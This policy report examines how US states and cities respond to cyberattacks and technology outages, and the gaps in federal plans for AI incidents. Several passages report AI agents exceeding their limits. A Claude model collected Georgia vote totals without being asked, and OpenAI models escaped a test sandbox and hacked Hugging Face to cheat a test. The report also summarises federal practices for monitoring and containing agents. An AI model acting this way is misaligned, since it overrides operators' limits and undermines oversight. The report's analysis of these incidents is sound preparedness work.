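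St. Paul's 911 service kept running during the city's response to a cyberattack, but police sometimes had to use radios instead of their laptops, according to the Minnesota Star Tribune's *St. Paul finds low-tech workarounds to keep city running through cyberattack response* (2025). Libraries lost their internet connection, payment portals went down, and the city set up temporary phone numbers for residents. The city made payroll its first priority after emergency services and paid staff on time on August 8.

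The city made its employees reset their passwords in person so they could get back onto the network safely. Over three days in August, more than 3,000 of them went to the Roy Wilkins Auditorium, where city staff and Guard members checked their identities and scanned their devices. The county and other partners still did not reconnect their email to the city's until August 20, after Moxfive had signed a statement that the city's email system was secure. Hospitals or agencies that had disconnected from a faulty AI model would probably want the same kind of assurance before reconnecting. It is less clear who could give it, because searching a network for known traces of an intruder is easier than showing that a model will behave as intended.

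Public internet at city buildings returned in mid-September. By October 22 the city had restored 75% of its systems (Route Fifty's *St. Paul officials still dealing with summer cyberattack’s fallout*, 2025), and it abandoned some old applications it could not restore. The immediate response cost $2.5 million, according to Hoodline's *Cyber Shakedown Sticks St. Paul With $2.5 Million Cleanup Tab* (2026). In February 2026 Walz authorized $1.2 million in state disaster assistance (FOX 9's *St. Paul cyberattack*).

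After Saint Paul refused to pay the ransom, the attackers published about 43 gigabytes of files from a parks department drive. The city did not finish identifying the people whose details were in the files until July 2026, so those people waited almost a year to be told. The City of Saint Paul's *Cyber Incident Report* (2026) puts their number at 12,484 and says some had their Social Security numbers exposed.

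### Nevada, 2025

The attack on Nevada began on May 14, 2025, when a state employee unknowingly downloaded a malware-infected copy of a common IT tool, which installed a hidden back door. The attackers moved through the state's network over the next three months. On August 24 they deleted the state's backups and encrypted its servers. Technicians in the Governor's Technology Office noticed the outage early that morning.

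The state closed government offices for several days, and several agencies lost their phones and websites. According to The Record, the most critical departments affected were health, motor vehicles and public safety. The technology office led the recovery and coordinated with more than 60 agencies, while the FBI investigated with help from the Department of Homeland Security. Outside firms, including Microsoft's incident response team and the security company Mandiant, did much of the specialist work. The outages lasted 28 days. State employees still received their pay on time, and the state recovered about 90% of the affected data.

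The direct cost was low for an attack on a whole state government. Employees worked 4,212 hours of overtime, for about $211,000, and contractors charged $1.3 million, which the state's cyber insurance covered (San Mateo Daily Journal's *Nevada ransomware attack started months before it was discovered, per report*). Cameron Call, of the Las Vegas security company Blue Paladin, thought the state had been lucky and doubted that the total counted the economic cost of having the government offline for so long. The figures for Colorado and St. Paul also cover only what governments spent on repairs, and leave out the time that residents and businesses lost.

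### The National Guard on civilian networks

Guard members are part-time soldiers, and their legal status during a mission determines who commands them and who pays.

| Status | Who commands | Who pays | Typical cyber work |
|---|---|---|---|
| State active duty | Governor | The state | Helping a city or state agency recover from an attack |
| Title 32 of the US Code | Governor | The federal government | Training, and missions that the Defense Department approves |
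| Title 10 of the US Code | President | The federal government | Defending military networks, or helping civilian agencies when a federal department asks |

Most National Guard help after a cyberattack on a state or city takes place on state active duty, because a governor can order it immediately without federal approval. *Emergency Executive Order 25-08* (Walz, 2025) used this status for St. Paul and charged the cost to the state's general fund. The order's stated reasons were that the attack was more than the city and its contractors could handle and that the city had asked for the Guard.

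Title 32 would shift the cost to the federal government and leave the governor in command, as it did for many Guard missions during COVID-19. However, it needs federal approval, which takes time. A unit can also help civilians during its ordinary federally funded training, for example by testing a county's defences. The Posse Comitatus Act, which bars federal troops from most law enforcement, does not apply to Guard members on state active duty or under Title 32. Reimbursement through the Stafford Act is possible in principle if the president declares an emergency, but none of the four attacks led to a declaration.

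The Guard's status does not by itself give it a right to enter anyone's network, so in practice its teams work with the owner's consent, usually under a written agreement about what they may look at and share. A city that has asked for help will sign readily, but a private company might not, particularly if it expected regulators to see the results.

Thirty-four Guard members served in St. Paul over 17 days, the first time Minnesota had activated its cyber forces. Lt. Col. Brian Morgan, who coordinates them, already had the phone numbers of everyone who came from the FBI, the Secret Service and the state police. The second activation came sooner after the attack. Hackers struck Winona County on April 6, 2026, and Governor Walz sent the Guard the next day on the same terms (Walz, 2026, *Emergency Executive Order 26-06*).

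These teams are small, however, and many of their members have civilian jobs in IT or security, which they leave when a governor calls them up. That matters little when one city is in trouble, but in a wider emergency the Guard could take engineers away from a hospital that needs them just as badly.

### State cyber annexes

Most states keep an emergency operations plan that covers every kind of disaster, with annexes for particular ones. The National Governors Association's *State Cyber Disruption Response Plans* (2019) reviewed the 15 states that had published a plan for cyberattacks serious enough to need a response from several agencies. Nine had written it as an annex to the emergency plan, and the rest used an appendix, a separate document or some other form. The association knew of other states with unpublished plans.

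The states' plans differed on when they would take effect. Connecticut and Massachusetts used five levels of severity, Maine used three, and five states had no scale. Washington State's plan took effect when the state operations centre opened after a request for help. In Wisconsin, the head of the state's technology division could raise the threat level to two, and the adjutant general, who commands the state's National Guard, decided on anything higher. Two states with similar scales could therefore assign different levels to the same attack.

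They also differed on who would lead. Six states put the technology agency in charge, three chose emergency management or homeland security, and six had the two share the job. Technology staff know the network, while emergency managers know how to feed 130 people and get an answer from FEMA. In Colorado, the response improved sharply once both were involved. Shared leadership suits an attack that has both technical and physical effects, provided the two agencies can agree.

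Colorado's plan was unusually clear about who would decide whether to stop an intrusion at once or let it continue for a while to gather evidence about the attacker, one of the hardest choices in a cyberattack. The state's technology office had that authority, but when the state was helping a city, the city decided. Investigators could face the same choice with an AI agent they wanted to watch before shutting it down.

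Federal agencies use a state's homeland security adviser as their main contact unless the governor names someone else. In a state where the technology agency leads the response, the first federal call could go to an office that is not running it. The association advised governors to name the right contact, train technology staff in incident command and sign agreements with the Guard before an attack. It also warned that a major attack across state lines could stretch the federal government, so states should be ready to respond without federal help.

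The Mississippi Emergency Management Agency's *Cyber Incident Annex* (2024) is a more recent example, based mainly on the federal cyber plan. When an incident is reported, officials establish the facts, choose one of four alert colours from green to red, and recommend whether to activate the annex. If they activate it, they notify federal, tribal and local officials and agree on the order in which to restore services. Otherwise, local authorities handle the incident themselves. In both cases, state agencies and local governments must report the incident to the state's fusion center, where police and other agencies pool intelligence. A federal intelligence officer works there. CISA's regional advisers are the first point of contact for technical help.

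The annex names the state technology department as its coordinating agency. It also says the Mississippi Cyber Unit, in a different department, will coordinate the state and federal response, and the emergency management agency will share coordination with both. The three could sort this out by phone in a small incident, but in a large one a mayor would not know which of them had the final say.

In the annex, Mississippi's officials also warn that several incidents at once could significantly hamper responders. They acknowledge that the state had no established channels for reaching its many local governments, including schools, counties and police departments. These bodies have the fewest IT staff and the greatest need for warnings. The alert colours are defined by hacking, viruses and "other malicious activity", so a faulty software update could shut down the same services as an attack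 without clearly meeting the criteria for any colour.

### The loss of shared support

For two decades, small governments got much of their cybersecurity help from the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which the non-profit Center for Internet Security runs. MS-ISAC served more than 18,000 state and local bodies, including school districts. Members could call an operations centre at any hour and got some protective tools free. They also received warnings about new attacks, so a town with one IT employee could learn within a day about an attack on a town in another state.

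The federal government paid for much of this through CISA. In March 2025 CISA cut about $10 million from MS-ISAC's funding, and on September 30 it ended the agreement. MS-ISAC has continued by charging members fees based on the size of their budgets. The small members that relied on it most are the most likely to drop out, and each departure removes a source of reports for everyone else.

CISA said it would support states and localities directly, with free scans for weaknesses, assessments, advice from its regional staff and help applying for grants. These services are useful but hard to expand at an agency that has lost a third of its workforce, and scanning one town's systems does not alert other towns to an attack in progress. Fusion centers share intelligence across state lines and can fill part of the gap. During the St. Paul attack, Minnesota's center sent technical signs of the intrusion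 to governments throughout the state.

The grants are running out as well. In 2021 Congress created the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program, with $1 billion over four years. States had to write a cybersecurity plan and pass at least 80% of the money to local governments, with a quarter of the total going to rural areas. Funding peaked at about $375 million for 2023 and fell to about $92 million for 2025. The share states had to contribute rose from 10% to 40% over the four years. Recipients could not spend the 2025 money on MS-ISAC services, just as those services stopped being free.

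The programme's legal authority lapsed at the end of September 2025. Congress revived it that November in a stopgap law, and the House voted the same month for a longer extension. But an extension renews only the legal authority, and the programme had no built-in funding to follow the original $1 billion.

Some states have started building their own replacements. Texas created a volunteer cyber response team in 2021 and a new agency, Texas Cyber Command, in 2025. Michigan has long kept a corps of vetted civilian volunteers, which the governors' association recommended as a model because a state could help only a limited number of victims in a large attack. These programmes favour states with money and a large technology industry. They also give each state a separate view of an attack, whereas MS-ISAC existed to combine the states' information.

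### Many victims at once

An attack on governments in several states would remove most of the advantages Texas had in 2019. Colorado needed about 130 people a day at the peak to recover one department. If 20 organisations of that size failed in the same week, they would need about 2,600 people a day at the same staffing level. Specialists are scarce, and many states and companies rely on the same few firms. Nevada could hire Microsoft and Mandiant in August 2025 partly because other states and companies were not facing the same emergency.

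Other forms of help would be strained in the same way. A governor whose own cities' systems were down would be slow to lend National Guard teams through EMAC, the interstate mutual aid compact. Insurers would face hundreds of claims at once, and some policies exclude attacks by foreign states, so cities could be arguing about who the attacker was before they knew whether they could afford the repairs.

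Priorities would also be harder to set. In Texas, one agency could put a police department ahead of a library in another town, but no state official can choose between a hospital in Ohio and a water plant in Georgia. Federal agencies can decide where to send their own staff, but they do not control state Guard teams, and private firms generally go first to customers whose contracts promise a quick response. The governors' association suggested that states rank their critical services by risk in advance, but each ranking would cover only one state. Michigan had begun ranking its services with a formula that its infrastructure operators could use voluntarily.

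Like the Texas attack, a failure in an AI service that many governments used would involve a single supplier and probably a single fault, so one repair might help everyone. But the Texas responders could visit every victim and check its machines within four days. A failure affecting thousands of customers in fifty states would leave most local governments to do the checking themselves, and the smallest would have less outside help than they had in 2019.

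## The technology outages of November 2026

A mild version of that problem occurred in autumn 2026. Hackers attacked hundreds of organisations around the world in October. Then, in mid-November, Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), several large companies and a spy agency all had failures within about a week. Investigators have found no sign that an attack caused the November failures, but for several days officials at every level had to respond without knowing whether they were connected.

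### Black October

Security experts named October "Black October". *After the 'Black October' hacking spree, another wave of cyberattacks* (Ma, 2026) lists the Federal Election Commission, Sony, John Deere and the State Bank of India among the victims. Hackers raised the temperature of freezers across Europe and at American military bases until the food spoiled. North Korean hackers stole $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, the largest theft of its kind.

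The most widespread danger came from two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. Researchers used AI models to find the flaws, which were about ten years old. On October 21 CISA had not yet seen anyone exploiting them. On October 26 it listed them as under attack and gave federal civilian agencies until October 29 to fix their systems (Lake, 2026, *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*). CISA cannot give orders to states, cities or companies, so they had to decide for themselves how fast to move.

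In some of the October incidents, hackers used AI to probe defences at machine speed, while others came from ordinary human error. In a few, AI agents did things nobody had asked them to do. Anthropic confirmed over the weekend of October 24 that one of its Claude models, working on an internal statistics project, had collected vote-count totals from a Georgia state website without being asked. The company first told the news site Axios that the model had got around a paywall. On Monday, eight days before the midterm elections, Georgia's secretary of state's office said Anthropic had confirmed that the model had used the state's public data site. Both said it had never reached individual voters' records. The harm was negligible, but the episode shows that early reports can be wrong even when the developer is cooperating and the question is simple.

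The attacks also used up the supply of outside help. Sygnia, an Israeli firm that helps hacked organisations recover, reached full capacity on October 29 after simultaneous calls from clients in Asia, Europe and the United States, according to The News International's *Cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026). Other firms were also turning victims away. St. Paul hired its recovery firm within a day of being attacked in 2025, but a city attacked in late October 2026 could not have counted on doing the same.

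### From Microsoft to the NSA

Microsoft 365 is the package of email (Outlook), messaging (Teams) and file storage (SharePoint) that many governments and companies rely on. It began to fail at 11:20 a.m. Eastern time on Thursday, November 12 (365Fanatic, *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, 2026). Microsoft posted its first public notice about an hour and a half later. After twelve hours, the outage had reached 74 countries, and Microsoft had ruled out a cyberattack but had no lasting fix (Stanciuc, *Microsoft's Outlook and Teams outage passes 12 hours*, 2026). Service returned late on Friday morning, almost 24 hours after the outage began.

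A four-month-old defect caused the Microsoft outage, according to Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026), which draws on Microsoft's preliminary report to customers. In July, engineers updated the gateway servers, which handle users' connections, to fix an earlier problem. The update contained a hidden fault that made the servers freeze under certain kinds of heavy load. Microsoft rolled out the update gradually over several weeks and saw nothing wrong, because its load tests used older, weaker machines that were less prone to the fault.

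On November 12, three ordinary conditions coincided. A failure in Teams about 15 hours earlier had pushed its traffic onto the same gateways, nearly 14% of gateway capacity was out of service, and American traffic was at its daily peak. Some servers froze. The system sent their traffic to healthy servers, which then froze too, and in under two hours more than 80% had stopped responding. When engineers restarted servers, the waiting traffic immediately overwhelmed the machines. The preliminary report attributed the missing capacity to an unrelated issue the day before, but Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), the final version of November 20, attributes it to planned maintenance.

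On Friday, November 13, the FAA halted flights across the country for more than four hours, the longest nationwide ground stop since the attacks of September 11, 2001. Radar and communications had become unreliable at 17 of the 22 regional centres that direct aircraft at high altitude. Airlines cancelled more than 10,000 flights.

Over the next few days, JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo, United Airlines and Apple had shorter disruptions. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military secrets, also temporarily lost its internal classified network.

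### How far AI explains the outages

The proposed link to AI is that it leads to hurried software repairs. AI tools find software flaws faster than people did, so software makers publish more of them. The same tools help attackers turn a published flaw into a working attack, so system owners have less time to test a repair before installing it. Hurried changes are more likely to break something, particularly where old and new equipment share a network.

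*AI is supercharging vulnerability discovery* (Quinlan, 2026) quotes figures from Randy Rose, who runs security operations at the Center for Internet Security, the non-profit behind MS-ISAC. Rose said that software makers and researchers had disclosed about 4,274 flaws in October 2025 and 17,060 in October 2026. He thought the number had risen because more people were looking, with better tools, not because software had become worse, and he said the rise was no reason to panic. About 90% of the disclosed flaws are not practically exploitable. That leaves roughly 1,700 from October 2026 that attackers might use, compared with about 430 a year earlier if the share was similar. A city's IT staff must also check each flaw in the products they use to find out whether it is exploitable.

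The evidence for the last step, from hurried repairs to the outages themselves, is much thinner.

| What failed | Stated cause | Does faster patching explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365, November 12–13 | A defect in a July update, exposed by heavy load and reduced capacity | Poorly. The update went out gradually and worked for more than three months |
| FAA network, November 13 | A new router, installed on a faulty line during an upgrade of old equipment | No. The work was part of a long-running replacement programme |
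| Banks, United Airlines and Apple, the following days | Maintenance and technical changes, in officials' general description | Possibly, but the description is too general to tell |
| NSA internal network, by November 17 | Maintenance related to PHP | Probably. AI tools had helped find the PHP flaws a few weeks earlier |

The explanation therefore fits one outage well, but it fits poorly with the two that did most of the damage. Microsoft also said that its AI agents were not responsible for its outage. Some of the apparent pattern may have come from heightened attention, since brief faults at a bank or an airline would normally get little national notice. The broader warning could still be right even if it does not explain that week's outages. Rose told governments to treat outages as a "new normal", because each disclosure adds another repair for small security teams to track, test and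 install.

Bryan Bedford, the FAA's administrator, told a House committee on December 1 that the agency's network failure began with a router in El Dorado, Arkansas. Technicians had tried and failed to install it on October 21. When they returned on November 13, the router still would not configure properly because of a flaw in the fibre-optic line, and a technician "ultimately forced it through". The router then flooded a backup copper line with signals and overwhelmed the wider network. L3Harris, the contractor, blamed an "incompatibility" between two types of router and said it had done thousands of similar upgrades without trouble. It has asked the router's maker to change its software. Bedford and L3Harris agree on the flood but not on who should have prevented it. *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (MPR News, 2026) reports both accounts.

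### Who spoke for the government

On the day of the ground stop, the White House said it had no indication of a "nefarious act" and unnamed sources told reporters that a network update had caused a crash (CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026)); both statements have held up.

The cabinet was less consistent. Boggs (2026) reports in *What caused the FAA ground stop?* that on November 14 Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blamed a faulty router and routine maintenance. Duffy also pointed to work by L3Harris on old equipment at a remote site, and the FAA later described the job as replacing copper wire with fibre. These accounts were compatible, but a worried traveller could have thought the story kept changing. Duffy also had an interest in stressing the age of the equipment. After the failure he nearly doubled the request to Congress for FAA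 funding, to $50 billion.

Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin made matters worse when he said on television, based on conversations with unnamed technology executives, that AI might be responsible. Nick Andersen, the acting director of CISA, which is part of Mullin's department, was more careful. On November 17 he said that CISA had found nothing to suggest malicious activity in the FAA failure, then referred further questions about it to Mullin and Duffy, and questions about the NSA to the Defense Department (Starks (2026), in *Cyberattack or no, parade of tech outages highlight need for resilient systems*). These referrals were proper, since each department knew its own system best. But the public mainly wanted to know whether the failures were connected, and a reporter who followed the referrals would have had to work that out by combining answers from several departments.

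At the House Homeland Security Committee's annual hearing on worldwide threats on November 18, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton said the outages were separate and not an orchestrated attack by a foreign power. He linked them to the growing pace of patching and upgrading, and to networks that combine equipment from different decades. Christopher Raia, the FBI's deputy director, testified that agents had found no sign of malicious activity and would keep working with the other agencies until they were "120 percent sure". Mullin testified that he was now "98 percent confident" that adversaries were not involved. Matishak (2026), in *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech*, notes that earlier statements by Mullin and Duffy had undercut the administration's attempts to reassure people.

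The next day, a week after the first outage, the White House replaced National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. His office coordinates cyber policy across the federal government and was the one best placed to answer for several departments at once. Accounts of his departure conflict. Two sources told Axios that it was amicable, while two White House officials said that the president's chief of staff, Stephen Miller, had pushed Cairncross out for lacking "strong cyber credentials". Other outlets reported a firing. *Trump replaces cyber chief after week of Tech Chaos* (Hanson, 2026) also cites two people who said the timing would let the Senate confirm a successor before Democrats took control in January. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, became acting director.

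Reporters then learned of an apparent breach of the FBI's national crime database on November 20, another of unclassified systems at three intelligence agencies on November 24, and a third of Cloud One, the Air Force's main cloud computing platform, on November 27. These reports did not contradict the officials' statements about the outages, which concerned different systems. But the public had just heard there was no cyberattack, and few people would have kept track of which assurance applied to which network.

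### What reached states and cities

The Microsoft outage did the most direct damage to state and local governments. Many lost access to email, and some also lost access to shared files and Teams. Austin announced on social media that its staff could not send or receive email. Baltimore said that city services were running normally but email was delayed. New York City's emergency managers warned residents that agencies might be slow to respond and that some online services might not work, according to ABC News' *Microsoft Outlook outage impacts governments, courts, hospitals and universities* (2026). Courts and Congress also lost access to email.

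None of this was an emergency by itself, but a city would also use email and shared files to ask its county for help, send the state a situation report or find its own emergency plan. If a serious incident had begun that Thursday afternoon, many officials would have started by looking for phone numbers. Rose advised governments to plan for a backup means of communication. It would also be sensible to store that plan somewhere that does not depend on the same supplier.

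False stories reached local officials during the outages. The most popular predicted a "global blackout" on November 17, the date of a FEMA emergency test. Foreign adversaries amplified some of the stories, while others were domestic conspiracy theories. Criminals registered web addresses that resembled real ones and used them to spread malware. The Center for Internet Security, a non-profit that had lost its federal funding for this work a year earlier, briefed state, local, tribal and territorial cyber leaders on the rumours. Local governments therefore had a way to learn that a story was false, but because the briefing was for cyber officials, a mayor's press office or a county 911 centre would have needed someone to pass it on.

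FEMA might have been expected to fill that gap. *Even FEMA officials are worried about the string of outages* (Ma, 2026), a *Washington Post* article, describes two of the agency's officials who had trouble believing the failures were a coincidence. One had withdrawn extra cash, and the other was fielding questions from former classmates about whether to prepare for an emergency. "This is scary, and there is no leadership," one of them said. FEMA did not respond to a request for comment. Two anonymous officials cannot speak for an agency of thousands, and the hearing had taken place by the time their remarks appeared. Still, if FEMA's own staff knew no more than their classmates, county emergency managers probably didn't either.

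Shoppers stocked up on emergency supplies at Costco and Walmart. An analyst at the bank Mizuho attributed part of Costco's extra sales to the outages and to apocalyptic talk on social media. As with petrol in 2021, people prepared for a shortage that the original failure had not caused, but this time no general shortage followed.

### Acting before the cause is known

Some of the response worked well. The FBI's cyber teams joined the investigations "from day one", so agents could look for an attacker while engineers restored service. If agents wait for proof of a crime, repairs may destroy the evidence first. The FAA ran the failing network and had the power to ground every aircraft, so it could make people safe before anyone understood the fault. Few agencies would have that advantage in an AI incident.

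Mullin's main proposal at the hearing was a call with companies about warning their customers before large upgrades. It would be voluntary, and Mullin stressed that the government was not pressuring anyone. Notice would let a hospital or a city put extra staff on duty and postpone its own changes. It would have done little in the two largest failures, because Microsoft's update was four months old and Bedford said it was a surprise that one router in Arkansas could disrupt the whole network. Early notice of a security repair can also alert attackers to the flaw. Notice would be more useful for AI models, because a new version can change how a customer's software behaves even when nothing breaks.

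The larger difficulty was that officials treated three questions as one. People could learn within hours what had failed and what to do about it. The government took about five days to jointly address whether an attack was responsible, and the public did not learn the exact fault in the FAA's network for 18 days. Officials who keep these questions separate can give useful instructions early, say that they do not yet know the cause, and promise another report at a set time. Raia set a good example at the hearing by giving the evidence so far and saying that the work would continue. Mullin's remark about AI was a guess, and in a real AI incident a guess from a cabinet secretary could lead hospitals to switch off systems that were working properly. A hasty denial could be just as harmful if it persuaded hospitals to keep using a faulty system.

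Agencies could also have used the federal cyber severity scale to agree on how serious the situation was before they knew its cause. Andersen argued similarly on November 17 that people care whether water and groceries keep arriving, not what interrupted them, which is mostly right for emergency managers.

The engineers' first steps depend on the cause of the failure. If a bad update caused it, the safest course is to stop installing updates until someone finds the fault, but if attackers are exploiting an unrepaired flaw, stopping updates leaves that flaw in place. After discovering the Cloud One breach, the Air Force blocked updates to applications already on the platform, according to Reuters. That limits what an intruder can change, but it also delays any repairs those applications need. A governor's technology office facing an unexplained failure would have to decide whether to block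 updates for hundreds of systems. It would need federal investigators to say early which cause looked more likely, even if they were far from sure.

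## Federal plans for AI incidents

No federal plan names the agency a governor should call if they suspect that an AI model caused an outage like those of November. Since January 2025, federal agencies have published several documents, each for a narrower purpose. None of them binds a company, a state or a city.

| Document | Force | Lead agency | Role of states and cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's AI playbook, January 2025 | Voluntary | CISA receives reports and passes on warnings | Can report and receive warnings like other users of AI |
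| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | White House policy for federal agencies | NIST, for standards and response frameworks; none for an actual incident | None in the passage on incidents |
| NIST's incident work, May 2026 | A programme of future guidance | NIST, for writing it | None assigned |
| Ten practices for AI agents, October 2026 | Voluntary | Three agencies wrote them jointly, as advice to companies | Possible victims, or users of AI agents |

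### Reporting attacks on AI systems

CISA published its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* on January 14, 2025, six days before President Trump returned to office. About 150 specialists from government and industry contributed through two exercises in 2024. The playbook explains how companies that build, supply or use AI can report attacks and weaknesses to CISA through its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative. CISA checks each report, compares it with what it already knows and warns others who may be exposed. The sender can attach a label that limits how widely recipients may share the information.

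CISA limited the playbook to security. It defines an AI cybersecurity incident as one in which someone or something, without lawful authority, endangers the secrecy, accuracy or availability of an AI system, of another system that depends on it, or of the information they hold. Stealing a model would qualify, and so would corrupting a company's training data. A hospital model that began recommending wrong doses after a faulty update probably would not, because nobody had broken in. The playbook relies for legal protection on the 2015 information-sharing law, which also focuses on attacks.

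### The AI Action Plan

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 covers AI failures as well as attacks. Its section on incident response aims to limit the damage to critical services if AI systems fail. It directs agencies to add AI to "existing incident response doctrine" and does not propose a separate plan.

The plan first assigned the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries. Their task was to ensure that response teams included AI in their standards, procedures and "fly-away kits", the portable equipment that responders take to a victim's site. The plan also called for changing the playbooks that federal civilian agencies follow after a cyberattack, which are separate from CISA's AI playbook. Agency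 security chiefs would have to consult their agency's chief AI officer and CAISI. The Department of Homeland Security was to set up a national centre for sharing warnings about threats to AI security.

These assignments cover preparation but do not say who would take charge during an incident. CAISI's role in an emergency is to advise security chiefs who consult it. The passage on incidents gives states no tasks, although the warning centre could have been useful to them. Two months after the White House proposed the centre, CISA ended its agreement with MS-ISAC, the warning network that states and cities already had.

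### NIST sorts the incidents

Ten months after the plan, NIST was still working out what an AI incident was. Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, a set of slides for a NIST workshop on May 14, proposed two categories:

- **AI under attack** covers hostile interference with an AI system, such as theft of the model or hidden instructions that hijack it. NIST took its working definition from CISA's playbook.
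- **Misuse or malfunction** covers harm that an AI system causes without anyone having compromised it. The examples run from a criminal who uses a model to help make a biological weapon to a chatbot that encourages a user's delusions and a failure in critical infrastructure.

NIST planned to update its cybersecurity guidance to cover attacks on AI, and to write new recommendations for misuse and malfunction, concentrating on national security and public safety. The slides included questions for participants about whether existing guidance was sufficient and whether AI incidents were really any different.

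The division in the slides is sensible for writing guidance, since people who already handle cyberattacks can largely handle attacks on AI. It is less useful to an emergency manager, because misuse and malfunction need different responders. Police would handle a plot to make a weapon, while engineers would handle a faulty model. The slides do not show whom either group would report to.

Guidance for buyers of AI was being published faster. On May 1, CISA (2026), the NSA and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand issued joint advice on adopting AI agents, which organisations were beginning to use for critical work.

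### The summer of escapes

The incidents that followed did not fit neatly into either of NIST's categories. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, reached the internet without permission and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. No one had instructed the models to do this. *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, calls it the first publicly known case of its kind and notes that the models did it to cheat on a cybersecurity test.

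Anthropic, Google and Meta then reported escapes of their own. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that many researchers at the companies think there may have been hundreds or even thousands more over the summer. That range is a guess, but its width suggests that the companies were monitoring their tests poorly. Chris Painter, the president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told Congress in October that companies relied almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor the models they were testing. There was too much data for people to read through.

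### The ten practices of October 2026

On October 16 three agencies issued advice on these incidents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) uses "super intelligence", or SI, for what most people call AI, as the Trump administration now prefers. NIST's contribution came from the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently CAISI under a new name. The practices fall into five stages:

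| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Build technical controls around the agents. 2. Get the organisation and its staff ready to respond. |
| Detect | 3. Watch for unexpected activity. 4. Check and protect the monitoring tools. |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence. 6. Limit the unwanted activity and shut it down. |
| Recover | 7. Confirm and strengthen containment before restarting any agent. |
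| Report | 8. Coordinate with those affected. 9. Notify the government. 10. Share information publicly. |

Much of the detail is ordinary cybersecurity applied to AI agents. The agencies want companies to give an agent access only to what its task needs, route any internet connection through a monitored gateway, and be able to stop the agent quickly. They advise companies to look for places where an agent could copy itself or leave messages for other agents, and security staff to assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in how a system is set up. They also recommend running drills, having humans as well as AI test the controls, and bringing in independent auditors. Johnson reports that the agencies want senior executives to take part in decisions to pause or restart a project.

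The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant action that nobody instructed and that gets around limits its operator set or implied. This is broader than loss of control, since it includes cases where the operator stops the agent within seconds. It excludes cases where an outsider hijacks an agent by hiding commands in a web page. The agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed in those cases, and different procedures apply. The two kinds of incident can look identical from outside, so the victim might not learn for days which one occurred.

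Whether an episode counts as an incident also depends on how people interpret the word "significant". The Claude model that collected Georgia's vote totals in October went outside its task but accessed only public data. One engineer might record that as a control incident and another as a near-miss, which the document defines separately. The agencies suggest that companies write their own scoring systems and list severity scores as an area for future work. The federal cyber plan already has a common severity scale from zero to five.

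When NSA (2026) promoted the practices four days later, it described control incidents as actions with real-world effects outside the user's intent. The joint document also counts incidents that never leave the company. A company that relied only on NSA's summary might therefore not report an escape it caught internally, even though such escapes are the best warning of worse ones.

Georgia's experience suggests what states could gain from the practices. A state whose website or water plant an agent had entered would be an affected party, and companies are supposed to set up a channel through which outsiders can report trouble. A county with a misbehaving system might not know whose agent was inside it, so the channel would need to be easy to find. But the practices are meant mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents. No federal rule requires companies to follow any of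 the ten, though some state laws do require reports.

### Who heard about the cryptography

A discovery in December 2026 tested how information travels when an AI model finds a problem. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which are designed to resist future quantum computers. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. Both companies moved up their own switch to the newer standards to the first half of 2027.

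They had told the federal government first. On December 2, three days before the public learned of the discovery, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the same move. The United States also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which, according to The Record, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use.

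There is no public sign so far that states or cities received their own warning. If they did not, state technology chiefs learned of the weaknesses from the news while the price of Bitcoin was falling sharply. One of the most useful things for them to know was whether the findings broke RSA-2048, a standard that protects online finance and much else. The Financial Times reported that they did not, but states should not have to depend on a newspaper for that information.

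There was a good reason to tell few people about the flaw. Security researchers usually warn those who can fix a flaw before publishing it, but this one had no quick fix because replacing cryptography takes years. The secret would soon have leaked if thousands of state and local bodies had known it.

A warning can leave out the secret, as the NSA's message did when it told network owners to speed up without explaining the mathematics. CISA could have sent state security chiefs much the same advice on the same day. The chiefs would then have known to list the systems that use older cryptography and to start with records that must stay private for decades, such as health and child welfare files, since a thief can copy encrypted files now and wait for a way to read them. The Department of Homeland Security already sponsors security clearances for some state officials, so it could have given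 a few of them a fuller account.

The companies appear to have acted responsibly, and they did so voluntarily. CISA's playbook covers attacks on AI systems, and nobody had attacked these systems. The October practices cover agents that exceed their instructions, but as far as the companies have said, the models were doing what researchers wanted. Neither document covers a model that finds a dangerous fact while working as intended. If one of the companies had decided to wait until spring, none of the four federal documents would have given the government grounds to object.

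### Extend the old plans or build something new?

Officials and researchers disagree about what should fill these gaps. The AI Action Plan calls for adding AI to the plans agencies already use, and the case for this is mostly practical. Emergency managers know those plans and have built relationships around them, and an unfamiliar plan would be hard to use in the first hours of a crisis. Colorado's responders worked far better in 2018 once they adopted a structure that emergency managers used for everything else. A separate AI plan would also add another candidate to lead the response whenever the cause was unclear. A county whose water system has failed does not know whether the cause is a cyber incident, an AI incident or a broken pump, and it should not have to choose the right plan before it can get help.

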